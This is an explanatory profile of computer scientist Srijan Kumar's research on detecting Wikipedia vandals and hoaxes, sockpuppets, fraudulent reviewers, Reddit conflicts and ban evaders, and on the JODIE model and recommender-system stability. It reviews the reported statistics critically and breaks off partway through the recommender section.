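# Srijan Kumar: his career and research from the University of Maryland to Georgia Tech

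## Who is Srijan Kumar, and what did he study for his doctorate at Maryland?

Srijan Kumar is a computer scientist who builds software to detect people who misuse websites, such as vandals, trolls and writers of fake reviews, and the false information they spread. He also works on making the AI models used for this harder to manipulate. IIT Kharagpur in India lists him as a 2013 computer science graduate. He received his doctorate from the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2017, then did postdoctoral research at Stanford University with Jure Leskovec. In January 2020 he joined Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, as an assistant professor. The university says he has also been a visiting researcher at Google AI. More recently, the Atlanta AI Week conference introduced him as chief executive of Lighthouz AI, a start-up he co-founded to automate companies' invoicing and payments.

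Kumar's work repeatedly uses classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as vandals and ordinary editors. A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it sorts correctly, but this figure means little without knowing how common each category is. If 4% of a site's editors are vandals, a program that labels every editor innocent is 96% accurate. Researchers therefore often also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen vandal a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen innocent editor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

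A network, or graph, is a set of items with links between them, such as shoppers linked to the products they have rated. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user, item or word, with similar users, items or words placed close together. Recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos to show each user, appear mainly in Kumar's later research.

### The dissertation

Kumar told the magazine Global Indian that he began studying malicious behaviour online after coming across trolling and harassment on Wikipedia and on Slashdot, a technology news site. At Maryland, he asked how malicious behaviour, which for him included both harmful users and harmful content, differs from ordinary behaviour, and whether a program can use the differences to detect it. In *Characterization and Detection of Malicious Behavior on the Web*, Kumar (2017) concluded that the two differ in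 their attributes, such as how fast somebody edits or how long an article is, and in their connections to other users and pages. He also concluded that either type of difference can be used to build a working detector.

V.S. Subrahmanian supervised the dissertation and chaired its committee, whose other members were Ashok Agrawala, John Dickerson, Christos Faloutsos and Jennifer Golbeck. In the acknowledgements, Kumar thanks Subrahmanian, Leskovec and Faloutsos, who was at Carnegie Mellon University, as his mentors. Kumar had therefore worked with Leskovec before taking the Stanford post. Their papers on hoaxes (April 2016) and sockpuppets (April 2017) both list Kumar's address as Maryland, and according to a footnote in the hoax paper, he did part of the research while visiting Stanford.

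The dissertation contains five studies and, according to Georgia Tech, earned Kumar two honours in 2018. One study is about trolls on Slashdot, where users can mark each other as friends or enemies. Kumar's program repeatedly deletes links that trolls may be using as cover, such as mutual friendships, and ranks the users again after each deletion. It found trolls with more than three times the precision of the best existing ranking method. The other four studies are about vandals, hoaxes, sockpuppets and fraudulent reviewers.

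### Vandals and hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia already had automatic defences against vandalism, chiefly ClueBot NG, which scores each edit with a neural network and undoes the worst. In *VEWS* (Vandal Early Warning System), Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian (2015) studied how editors move around the site rather than the text of their edits. Their dataset covered all 17,027 users who registered between January 2013 and July 2014 and whom administrators blocked for vandalism in that period, plus 16,549 randomly chosen users who registered in the same months and were not blocked. Together these users made 770,040 edits.

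For each pair of consecutive edits by one person, the team recorded how much time had passed, whether the second page was an article or a "meta-page" (typically a page for discussing edits), whether the person had edited it before, and how closely links and shared categories connected the two pages. These features combine into 60 possible states, and a 60-by-60 table recorded how often an editor moved from each state to every other. An auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, reduced the table's 3,600 numbers to 400, which served as an embedding of the editor. The team added eleven patterns that appeared much more often in one group than in the other, and fed these and the embedding into a standard classifier.

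VEWS correctly classified 87.82% of users as vandals or ordinary editors when the team trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating through all ten. It reached 77.4% using only each user's first edit, because 64.77% of ordinary editors began on a meta-page and only 10.34% of vandals did. Vandals also made 70% of their edits to unfamiliar pages within 15 minutes of their previous edit, compared with 54.3% for ordinary editors.

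To compare VEWS with ClueBot NG, Kumar and colleagues counted a user as a vandal once the bot had undone one of their edits. By that rule, ClueBot NG reached 71.4% and needed an average of 3.78 edits to catch a vandal, compared with 2.13 for VEWS. The comparison is a little unfair to ClueBot NG, which is designed to judge edits, not people. The more informative result is that the two systems missed different vandals. VEWS caught 3,746 whom the bot never reverted, the bot caught 1,119 whom VEWS missed, and the two combined reached 88.6% from a user's first 20 edits.

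The accuracy figure comes from a sample in which half the users are vandals, but Kumar puts the share on the real site at 3–4% of editors. VEWS identified about 92% of vandals and wrongly flagged about 13% of ordinary users. At those rates, among 1,000 editors of whom 35 are vandals, it would flag about 32 vandals and 125 innocent people, so roughly four in five warnings would be false. Administrators could tolerate that in a list of accounts to watch, which is the use the team had in mind, but it would be a poor basis for automatic blocking.

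The labels count as vandals only the users administrators blocked, so a vandal who was never blocked could sit in the sample as an ordinary user. The study shows that a program can recognise the sort of vandal Wikipedia was already catching, and do so sooner. In 2017 Kumar wrote that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, would implement parts of VEWS, and Georgia Tech later described his methods as in production there.

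Hoaxes are a different problem, since their authors want them to last. For *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) gathered 21,218 deleted articles from the English Wikipedia. Each had passed patrol, the check that volunteers make on new pages, and an editor had flagged it as a hoax before the community deleted it. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of patrol, but about one in a hundred lasted more than a year. Few people read the typical hoax, but 1% of hoaxes that survived at least a week drew at least 100 views a day.

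The team then compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, with legitimate articles created on the same days. The hoaxes were longer, with a median of 134 words against 71, and had fewer links for their length. The pages they linked to were less related to one another. Real subjects tend to be mentioned in other Wikipedia articles long before they get their own. Under 5% of legitimate articles had their first such mention less than an hour before creation, compared with 24% of successful hoaxes. Anonymous users had inserted 45% of the first mentions for successful hoaxes, against 19% for legitimate articles, and the team suspected that many of these users were the hoaxers preparing for their articles. A quarter of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3% of legitimate articles.

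A classifier that used these features distinguished hoaxes from legitimate articles with 91% accuracy on a balanced sample, and an AUC of 0.98. The team also showed people pairs of articles, told them that one in each pair was fake, and asked them to identify it without searching the web or following links. People chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The classifier scored 86% on the same test.

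The human raters saw only the page, though, and well-formatted pages tended to fool them. The classifier also had the creator's editing history and the record of earlier mentions, and Kumar reports that information about the creator alone gives an AUC of 0.89. The result is therefore weak evidence that a machine reads an article more shrewdly than a person does, because the most useful information is somewhere a casual reader never looks.

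All of these numbers, including the reassuring figure of 90% caught within an hour, leave out hoaxes that nobody ever found. To look beyond the hoaxes it had already labeled, the team ran the classifier over Wikipedia's revision history in search of ones still standing. The classifier flagged an article on "Steve Moertel", supposedly a Cairo-born American popcorn entrepreneur, which had survived for 6 years and 11 months. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted it, but this discovery doesn't show how many others remain.

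### Sockpuppets

A sockpuppet is an extra account run by a person who already has one on the same site. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied sockpuppets using data from Disqus, a company that hosts comment sections. Disqus supplied the full record of nine communities, including those of CNN, Fox News and Breitbart. Together, the nine had about 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts.

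Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets in this record, so the team treated two accounts as belonging to one person if they posted from the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), in the same discussion, within 15 minutes of each other, and did so in at least three discussions. To avoid catching strangers behind a shared office or national connection, the team first discarded the most-used 5% of addresses and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses. The rule identified 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, mostly pairs. The count includes each person's main account.

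The writing in an owner's two accounts was more alike than the writing in either account and that of a comparable ordinary user. This was evidence against an idea the team wanted to test, that such people lead double lives, with a respectable account and a nasty one. In 30% of pairs one account supported the other in discussions, in 10% one attacked the other, and the rest stayed neutral. Some owners gave their accounts very different display names, apparently to pass as separate people, while others didn't hide the connection. Kumar found this disguise in 74% of the supportive pairs and 58% of the attacking pairs. Having two accounts is not malicious in itself, and the team thought some people used them for different topics.

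The classifier predicted whether two accounts shared an owner with an AUC of 0.90, but detected whether a single account was a sockpuppet with an AUC of only 0.68. The weaker result is not surprising, because the differences in language were slight. "I" and related words made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words and 7.4% of other people's, a difference that is statistically reliable in a data set this size but nearly useless for judging one commenter.

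The 0.90 may also partly reflect the rule used to identify sockpuppets. The team reports that sockpuppet pairs tend to post in the same discussions at the same time, but the rule had selected them for doing so. The accounts' activity was also the classifier's strongest group of clues, with an AUC of 0.86 by itself in the dissertation, so the classifier may have partly relearned the rule. Two housemates who argue under the same news stories would count as sockpuppets under that rule, while it would miss someone who switched connections between accounts.

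### Fraudulent reviewers and the test at Flipkart

A fraudster on a shopping site may leave behind only star ratings and their timestamps. *FairJudge* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this case, which they published in 2018 as REV2. The co-authors included Faloutsos, Subrahmanian and two employees of Flipkart, the Indian online retailer.

REV2 treats the site as a network of users and products joined by ratings, and rescales every rating to run from −1 (one star) to +1 (five stars). It then computes three unknowns. The fairness F(u) of a user u runs from 0 to 1, as does the reliability R(u, p) of the rating that u gave to product p. The goodness G(p) of a product runs from −1 to +1. Each depends on the others:

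- F(u) = the average of R(u, p) over all the ratings that u has given
- R(u, p) = ½ × (F(u) + 1 − |score(u, p) − G(p)| ÷ 2)
- G(p) = the average of R(u, p) × score(u, p) over all the ratings that p has received

Fair users give reliable ratings. A rating is reliable if it comes from a fair user and is close to the product's true quality, and the reliable ratings determine that quality. These definitions are circular, so the program sets every score to 1 and recalculates them in turn until they stop changing.

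Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo each give a kettle +1 and a lamp −1, while Dan gives the kettle −1 and the lamp +1. In the first round all ratings still have reliability 1, so the kettle's goodness is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Ana's rating of the kettle misses that by 0.5, which makes its reliability ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.25) = 0.875. Dan's misses by 1.5, which gives ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.75) = 0.625. The lamp is the mirror image, with goodness −0.5 and the same reliabilities, so Ana's fairness becomes 0.875 and Dan's 0.625. Further rounds pull them apart:

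| Round | Goodness of the kettle | Fairness of Ana, Ben and Cleo | Fairness of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.4375 |
| Final | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Kumar and colleagues proved that the process always converges. After t rounds, every reliability score is within (3/4)^t of its final value, so the process takes at most 53 rounds if it stops when no score changes by more than a millionth.

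The example also shows a weakness. Dan loses because he is outnumbered, so the calculation would give the same result if he were the honest customer and the other three were accounts a rival had bought.

Two additions make the method less dependent on the vote. The first is for new users, whose few ratings are weak evidence of how fair they are. REV2 adds α imaginary ratings with reliability 0.5 to each user's average. With α = 2, Dan's fairness after round one would be (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.625) ÷ 4 = 0.56, and Ana's would be 0.69, so both stay closer to 0.5 than their ratings alone would put them. The second addition includes in the same average a score for how normal the timing of the user's ratings is. Timing can be strong evidence that a user is unfair. On Bitcoin OTC, a network where traders rate one another, the user with the worst fairness score had given 3,500 ratings, all of +0.5 and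 nearly all 15 seconds apart. REV2 makes the corresponding two corrections for products.

The team ran the program with 1,296 combinations of weights for these additions. When they had no labelled users, they averaged the results, and when they had some, they trained a classifier to identify which combinations were reliable. With labels, REV2 beat nine other methods on all five networks tested, with an AUC of at least 0.85 on each.

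Labels made a large difference to REV2's performance on Flipkart's network, which had 1.1 million users and 3.3 million ratings. Without them, REV2 did worse than two older methods at ranking unfair users. Its average precision, which is higher when known fraudsters are near the top of the ranking, was 57%, against 86% and 80% for the older methods. With labels from Flipkart's fraud investigators, it came first with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.82 for the runners-up. The team then sent the investigators the 100 users REV2 rated least fair, and they judged 80 of them fraudulent. That same year, Kumar wrote that Flipkart was using the algorithm in production.

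Eighty out of a hundred is good evidence that the top of the list was worth an investigator's time, and it comes from working professionals, whose judgment the vandal and sockpuppet studies lack. It doesn't measure how many fraudsters were further down the list. The investigators also supplied both the training labels and the verdict, so any kind of fraud they habitually overlooked would be missing from both.

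At the end of his dissertation, Kumar raised a problem with all of these detectors. They learn from past records, but malicious users can change their habits once a site starts using a detector against them. Some of the clues would be very easy to fake. A vandal who knew about VEWS could begin with a harmless comment on a discussion page, and a paid reviewer could wait a day between ratings. Kumar suggested modelling malicious users and detectors as players in a game who keep adapting to each other.

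## What did he work on at Stanford with Jure Leskovec?

Kumar's dissertation mostly judged individual accounts by their past behavior. At Stanford, he studied how communities attack one another and built a model that predicts what a user will do next. His mentor there, Jure Leskovec, is a computer scientist who researches social networks, machine learning and drug discovery, according to Stanford's *Jure Leskovec* page.

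Kumar's Georgia Tech page gives the order of his posts but not their dates. A recruitment profile, Stackforce's *Srijan Kumar, Ph.D*, places him at Stanford from July 2017 to July 2019 and at Google AI from then until December 2019, though its education section starts the Stanford post in May 2017. These dates fit the addresses on his papers, which are Stanford in April 2018 and both Stanford and Georgia Tech in August 2019, a few months before he started in Atlanta. The profile mentions Google projects on language models and graph neural networks (neural networks that learn from the links in a network), but no particular paper or product.

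### Conflict between Reddit communities

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own subject. In 2018, Kumar published *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* with William Hamilton, Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky, all at Stanford. They studied what happens when members of one subreddit go to another in large numbers. They used 1.8 billion comments made by over 100 million users in 36,000 communities from January 2014 to April 2017.

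Nobody had labelled the conflicts, so the team had to define them. It began with 137,113 posts that each linked to a post in another community. For each link, it counted the comments that members of the linking community left on the linked post in the 12 hours before and the 12 hours after the link appeared. It treated people as members if, in the previous 30 days, they had commented in the linking community but not in the linked one. The team made the same count for a similar post that nobody had linked to. These comments rose 1.6-fold on the comparison posts and 8.8-fold on the linked ones. The team counted any rise above 1.6-fold as a "mobilization", which gave 22,075 cases.

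The last step was to separate hostile links from harmless ones. Paid online workers rated 1,020 pairs of posts, and a classifier trained on their ratings sorted the rest. The study's conflicts are the 1,809 mobilizations that began with a hostile post. In one, a user of r/conspiracy linked to a thread in r/Documentaries and called its members "brainwashed idiots" for rejecting a conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks. Several r/conspiracy members followed the link and posted angry comments.

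The definition is rough, since a rise from one comment to two would count as a mobilization. The classifier was 80% accurate in tests and labelled only 8% of posts hostile. If that accuracy held for the full set, it would have mislabelled 20% of posts. At most 8% could have been neutral posts labelled hostile, so at least 12% would have been hostile posts labelled neutral, which is more than it correctly identified as hostile.

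The press reported that fewer than 1% of the communities that posted links started 74% of the conflicts, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. These percentages don't adjust for size, and larger subreddits have more chances to start conflicts. Still, they suggest that moderators could prevent many attacks by watching a short list of communities. The people who posted the hostile links were unusually active in their own community. Those who followed them were less attached to it, making 17% of their recent comments there, compared with 30% for similar members who stayed out.

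Discussion in the community under attack immediately became much nastier. Moderators deleted 20.5% of comments, compared with 0.8% in comparison threads. Attackers also concentrated on a few people. The team measured how closely reply chains tied each defender to the attackers, and 83% of defenders scored zero while about 1% scored at least ten times the average. Over the following month, defenders made a smaller share of their comments in the community and attackers made a larger share of theirs, which the team called "colonization". Links without hostility had no significant effect on the existing members.

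Kumar and his co-authors then asked whether defenders should ignore attackers or argue with them. They compared the 10% of conflicts after which defenders became most active with the 10% after which they withdrew most. In the first group, defenders had replied to attackers more often, and more angrily than attackers replied to them. The team suggested that a fierce defence may work better than silence. The evidence for this is weak, because people who care a lot about a community are probably more likely both to argue for it and to stay.

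The team also built a model to predict whether a link would mobilize anyone at all, using the text of the post and embeddings of its author and the two communities. Its best version reached an AUC of 0.76, against 0.67 for a standard classifier using hand-picked features. The abstract presents this as predicting conflict, but 92% of the mobilizations were not hostile, so moderators would need to combine the model with the imperfect hostility classifier to get a warning of an attack.

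This research covers only conflicts that start with a link and an openly hostile post. In *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, Datta and Adar (2018) at the University of Michigan instead inferred conflicts from how communities reward and punish individual users. They found that the targets of hostility shift over time.

### JODIE: predicting what a user will do next

Online shops and social networks often represent each user by an embedding and update it whenever the user does something. The embedding usually stays the same between visits, so a shopper who comes back after a month gets the same recommendations as one who comes back the next day. In *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks*, Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec (2019) proposed JODIE (Joint Dynamic User-Item Embeddings), a model that also estimates how the embedding changes while the user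 is away. An "item" can be a product, a song, a subreddit or a Wikipedia page.

JODIE has two recurrent neural networks, which are networks that keep a running summary and revise it after each event. One handles users and the other handles items. When user u interacts with item i at time t, each network uses the other's latest embedding:

- u(t) = σ(W₁u(t⁻) + W₂i(t⁻) + W₃f + W₄Δᵤ)
- i(t) = σ(V₁i(t⁻) + V₂u(t⁻) + V₃f + V₄Δᵢ)

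Here u(t⁻) and i(t⁻) are the user's and the item's embeddings just before the interaction, and f describes the interaction itself, such as the kinds of words in a post. Δᵤ and Δᵢ are the times since the user's and the item's previous interactions. The model learns the weights W and V from data, and σ maps every result to between 0 and 1. When a listener plays a song, the model therefore uses the embeddings of both to update each one.

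The projection then estimates the user's embedding after a further time Δ:

û(t + Δ) = (1 + w) × u(t), where w = WₚΔ

The multiplication is entry by entry, and Wₚ is a list of learned rates, one for each entry. Suppose an embedding has two entries, 0.5 and 0.2, with rates of 0.1 and −0.05 a day. The projection equals the embedding when no time has passed, then becomes (0.55, 0.19) after one day and (0.7, 0.16) after four.

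This is a simple model of how people change. Each entry changes linearly over time until the user acts again, and its proportional rate is the same for every user. The team tried non-linear versions, but those predicted less accurately.

JODIE predicts a user's next item from the user's projected embedding, the current embedding of the last item they chose, and fixed embeddings that represent the lasting traits of the user and that item. It outputs an embedding for the next item and recommends the real items whose embeddings are closest. Most earlier models scored every item separately for every user, which becomes slow when there are millions. During training, JODIE adjusts its weights to bring the predicted embedding closer to that of the item the user actually chose, with a penalty for embeddings that change too much between interactions.

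Training such a model is normally slow, because each interaction changes embeddings that later ones need. The team's t-Batch method puts interactions in the same batch only if they share no user and no item. Each interaction goes into the earliest batch after those that already contain its user or its item. If Ana edits page 1, Ben edits page 2 and then Ana edits page 2, Ana's first edit and Ben's edit can run together. Her second edit has to wait for the next batch, because it needs the updated embeddings of both Ana and page 2. On the Reddit data, t-Batch cut one pass through the training data from 43.5 minutes to 5.1.

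Kumar and his co-authors compared JODIE with six other models. Four were recurrent networks for recommendation: LSTM, Time-LSTM, RRN and LatentCross. CTDNE builds embeddings from random walks through a network. DeepCoevolve, the most similar to JODIE, also couples a user network with an item network, but JODIE trained 9.2 times faster. Each dataset covered one month and about 1,000 items. They trained the models on the first 80% of interactions and tested them on the last 10%. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives 1 point when the real next item is top of the model's list, ½ when it is second, ⅓ when it is third, and so on, then averages the points.

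| Data | Interactions | Best rival | Rival's MRR | JODIE's MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 672,447 | RRN | 0.603 | 0.726 |
| Wikipedia edits | 157,474 | RRN | 0.522 | 0.746 |
| LastFM song plays | 1,293,103 | LatentCross | 0.148 | 0.195 |

JODIE's large gains on Reddit and Wikipedia are hard to interpret because people often post in the same subreddit or edit the same page twice in a row. The paper reports that such repeats make up 61% of interactions on one site and 79% on the other, but its text and table assign these figures to opposite sites. If the test period was typical, a rule that always ranked the user's last item first would score at least 0.61 and 0.79 on the two sites. That would beat all six competing models on both sites and JODIE on one. Partly because of these repeats, JODIE receives the user's last item as an input, which may account for some of its lead. LastFM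 is a more convincing test because only 8.6% of plays were repeats, and JODIE beat the best competing model there by 32%.

The team also tested whether JODIE could predict when a user was about to be banned or a student was about to drop out of an online course. The dropout data covered 7,047 students and 4,066 dropouts. JODIE's AUC was 0.756 for dropouts, 0.831 for Wikipedia bans and 0.599 for Reddit bans, compared with 0.711, 0.804 and 0.586 for the best rival on each. The paper reports a 12% gain, but this is an average of comparisons with one rival at a time, and the gains over the best rival on each task are 2% to 6%. The Wikipedia data included only 217 bans, and the test used the last fifth of the data, so a small lead there may be luck. The AUC for Reddit bans is too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing to be much use to Reddit.

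The size of the gains also depends on how they are calculated. *Learning Dynamic Embeddings from Temporal Interactions* (2018), an earlier version by the same three researchers, reported gains of up to 22.4% in predicting next items and up to 4.5% in predicting changes in a user's status. Those figures match the simple differences between scores, such as 0.746 minus 0.522, while the 2019 version divides the difference by the competing method's score.

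Other researchers have since used JODIE in their own work. *Interaction Order Prediction for Temporal Graphs* (2023) adapts it to networks with only one kind of member, such as people who message each other, and uses its embeddings to predict the order of interactions. *Bottleneck Analysis of Dynamic Graph Neural Network Inference on CPU and GPU* (2022) examines the speed of JODIE and other models, and classes JODIE as a dynamic graph neural network, meaning one for networks that change over time. According to Kumar's Georgia Tech page, courses at UC San Diego, Purdue and LMU Munich have taught JODIE.

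On Y Combinator's *Lighthouz AI* page, Kumar writes, "I pioneered dynamic graph neural nets." That is too strong if it means he started the field. The JODIE paper cites DeepCoevolve from 2016, DyRep from March 2018 and an October 2018 paper by Yao Ma and colleagues titled "Dynamic graph neural networks". The first version of JODIE appeared that December. Kumar and his co-authors called it a coupled recurrent neural network and claimed that its projection, its direct prediction of an item's embedding and its batching method were new. They pointed out that DyRep and Ma's model need lasting links, such as friendships, while JODIE handles momentary events, such as clicks. It would be fairer to call Kumar an early contributor whose model others found useful.

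### Deception in group video

Kumar and Leskovec also worked with Subrahmanian, by then at Dartmouth College, on detecting deception in videos of people playing Resistance, a party game in which a few secret deceivers try to mislead everyone else. *Deception Detection in Group Video Conversations using Dynamic Interaction Networks* (Kumar, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used 26 games with 185 players. The team turned earlier software's estimates of who was looking at whom into a network for each second of play.

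Deceivers knew who their partners were and looked at them less than at other players. The team's program, DeceptionRank, therefore links players more strongly the less they look at each other. It gives each player a starting score based on how much they speak, how often their gaze moves and how much attention they get, then raises the scores of players who avoid looking at others with high scores. A classifier uses the final scores to identify the deceivers. On one-minute clips it reached an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.623 for the best alternative, which combined eight existing methods. On clips longer than ten minutes, the two performed about equally well.

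The result of 0.753 is probably optimistic, because the team chose the behaviours for the starting score by comparing deceivers with other players in the same 26 games it later used for testing. The program also did worse in games the deceivers won by fooling the other players, where they behaved much like everyone else. Every game included deceivers by design, but a program for job interviews or sales calls would have to handle many conversations in which nobody is lying.

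## What has his group at Georgia Tech studied and found?

When Kumar arrived in Atlanta, he founded a research group called CLAWS, the Computational Lab for the Web and Society. Its early aims included countering health misinformation and predicting money laundering and mass shootings, according to Georgia Tech's *Improving the Safety and Well-being on the Web and in Society*, a news item from March 2020. The pandemic soon changed the group's priorities. In *Advances in AI for web integrity, equity, and well-being*, Kumar (2023) recalls watching false cures, 5G conspiracy theories and anti-Asian hatred spread that spring, and turning his research towards them.

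On his Georgia Tech page, Kumar describes his research as "AI for Security and Security for AI". The first part continues the work of his dissertation, with software that finds harmful users and content, and adds tools for people who want to correct false claims. The second is the study of how easily somebody can manipulate an AI model, and how badly small accidental changes in its data can disrupt it.

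### Who corrects false claims?

Professional fact-checkers mostly publish on their own websites and rarely argue with people who spread false claims. To find out who does argue with them, Micallef, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation*, collected 155,468 English tweets from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic about either fake cures, such as garlic and salt, or the theory that 5G masts caused the disease. The team included Kumar, his doctoral student Bing He and Mustaque Ahamad, also of Georgia Tech.

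Two of the researchers labelled 4,800 tweets by hand as false claims, rebuttals or irrelevant, and a classifier trained on these sorted the rest. In tests, when it classified a tweet as a rebuttal, it was right about 76% of the time for fake cures and 81% for 5G. It found roughly 33,000 rebuttals and 33,000 false claims.

The paper's best-known result is that ordinary users wrote 96% of the rebuttals, but its counts give nearly 99%, and it doesn't explain the difference. Fact-checkers posted 441 tweets, while other users posted 26,229 about 5G and 8,184 about fake cures. (The paper gives the total for other users as 33,413, but the two numbers add up to 34,413.)

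The team counted every account that didn't belong to a fact-checking organisation as "ordinary", so a newspaper or a hospital would qualify. For fake cures, they reported a follower count of 40,295 for these accounts, against 6,052 for accounts spreading the claims, which suggests that some of them were quite prominent. The result is good evidence that fact-checkers wrote few of the rebuttals on Twitter, but weaker evidence that the general public wrote the rest.

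About 67% of the ordinary users' rebuttals linked to no evidence, and these contained more swearing than those with links. Only 4% of the links led to fact-checking sites. The researchers checked 300 of the tweets with links and found reliable evidence in 204.

The numbers of false claims and rebuttals rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.88 for fake cures. The team concluded that users were countering misinformation at the same rate as others spread it. But both numbers would rise whenever a subject was in the news, and the comparison doesn't show that people who saw a false claim also saw a rebuttal.

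### Software that writes the correction

Software might help people who already argue with false posts do it better. He, Ahamad and Kumar built MisinfoCorrect, a program that drafts counter-responses, or replies that dispute or correct a false post (*Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, 2023). They began with 754 real counter-responses to tweets making false claims about Covid vaccines, such as that they contain microchips. Of these replies, 38% were rude and 76% gave no evidence, so the team trained 17 students to write better ones and kept 591 of the students' replies.

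MisinfoCorrect uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It first learns from the collected replies and then improves by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes replies and receives a score for each. The score r is a weighted sum of five rewards, for politeness, refuting the claim, giving evidence, fluency and relevance to the post. Training then minimises

L = −r × log p(reply | post)

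where p is the probability that the model gives to the reply it has just written. Minimising L makes replies more probable, and the push is stronger for those with high scores.

The rewards partly conflict. When the team rewarded only politeness, the politeness score rose from 0.874 to 0.953, but the refutation score fell from 0.831 to 0.724. Rewarding only refutation had the opposite effect. With all five rewards, the program scored 0.914 for politeness and 0.930 for refutation, and it beat five other text generators on every measure.

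Those scores come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards, so the program had been trained to do well on them. The human test is more useful, though small. Two people compared each pair of replies without knowing their origin, and the team kept only the cases where they agreed. They preferred MisinfoCorrect to the real reply in 76% of 46 cases. They also compared it with DialoGPT, a similar model trained on the same replies without the rewards, and preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 cases and DialoGPT in 11, and rated the two equal in 15. So most of the improvement over real replies probably came from the better examples, and the reinforcement learning may have added little.

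None of the five rewards measures whether the evidence in a reply is true, so a user would need to check a draft before posting it. The intended use, a website where people paste in a false post and receive suggestions, would allow for that check. The team also didn't test whether the replies changed anybody's mind.

### People who come back after a ban

After moderators ban an account, its owner can open another. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar studied this kind of ban evasion on Wikipedia in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022). Ban evaders use their accounts one after another, unlike the sockpuppeteers in Kumar's dissertation, who ran several at once. Gaurav Verma was another of Kumar's doctoral students.

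The team started with 18,707 groups of accounts, each of which Wikipedia's moderators had traced to a single owner. In each group, it looked for a banned "parent" account and the "child" account that the owner opened next. It kept only the earliest pair in each group, which left 8,551 pairs.

The typical evader returned within five days. Evaders had been less obvious offenders than other banned users. Their original accounts lasted a median of 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with 4 hours and 3 edits for banned users who didn't return. Moderators usually caught the new account faster than the old one, but 32% of new accounts lasted longer. The owners of these longer-lasting accounts swore less than before and chose usernames less similar to their old ones, though they returned to the same pages more often than evaders caught quickly.

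The researchers then trained simple classifiers for four tasks. The last row uses MRR, the ranking score from the JODIE tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a banned user will return | Other banned users | AUC 0.78 |
| Recognise a returning user after three edits | Harmless new users | AUC 0.85 |
| Recognise a returning user once somebody reports the account | Other malicious users | AUC 0.90 |
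| Find the returning user's earlier account | About 50 recently banned accounts | MRR 0.97 |

The prediction result may be based on very few people. The paper reports 2,555 test accounts, with one evader for every 120 others, which is about 21 evaders unless one of the figures is a misprint.

The other tasks are easier than a moderator's job. To recognise a returning user, the classifier judges whether an account and one particular banned account belong to the same person. A moderator doesn't know which banned account to check, and the team retrieved 1.35 million records of banned accounts from Wikipedia. Comparing every newcomer with even a small part of that list would produce many chance matches. The matching result is strong, but it applies to a shortlist of 50.

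The data also cover only evaders whom moderators caught and banned again. The classifiers rely on shared pages and similar writing, which a human investigator would notice too, so someone who returned with new interests and a new style would probably be missing from the data. That group could be large. The paper cites a Reddit estimate that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders. Niverthi and his co-authors say moderators shouldn't punish anyone on suspicion alone, and recommend the tools only as an aid in egregious cases.

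### Harmful content in other languages

Verma also worked with Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who studies social media and mental health, on the problem that developers build many detectors mainly for English. The team translated the same material into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Hindi and Chinese, and tested how well language models recognised fake news, crisis information and emotions. Kumar reports that the models did consistently worse outside English, so the same harmful post would be more likely to escape detection in Hindi than in English. Giving the models the accompanying images as well as the text narrowed the gap.

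Yiqiao Jin, another doctoral student, later led a study with De Choudhury, Verma and Kumar that compared how language models answer health questions in different languages. They published it in 2024 as *Better to Ask in English*.

### Recommendations that change for no good reason

The group has also tested how reliable deployed fraud detectors are, but its most detailed work on "Security for AI" concerns recommender systems. Doctoral student Sejoon Oh led much of that work.

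A recommender system learns a single set of weights from all users' histories. Retraining it without a few of those clicks changes the weights slightly for everyone. Many items have nearly equal scores, so a slight change can reorder them. One customer's accidental click can therefore change what a stranger sees, and an attacker can cause such changes on purpose.

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, measured how small changes to training data affect three recommender systems. On LastFM, the song data that Kumar had used to test JODIE, they deleted a random 0.1% of the plays used for training. For a system called TiSASRec, the old and new top-ten lists shared only about four songs on average (a Jaccard similarity of 0.275, where 1 means the same ten songs). When they chose the deletions with CASPER, their earlier method for finding the records that influence the most later ones,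 the lists shared about three.

FINEST makes an already trained system more stable in these steps:

1. It records the system's ranked list for every training example, to serve as a reference.
2. It randomly selects 1% of the interactions and deletes them, replaces their items or inserts new ones before them.
3. It trains the system on the altered data, with a penalty for departing from the reference lists.
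4. It repeats the second and third steps 50 times, with a new random selection each time.

The penalty covers the top K items in the reference list and the K items just below them. If s(k) is the new score of the item that was originally in place k, the penalty for one list is

the sum of max(s(k+1) − s(k) + 0.1, 0) for k = 1 to K−1, plus the sum of max(s(k+K) − s(k) + 0.1, 0) for k = 1 to K

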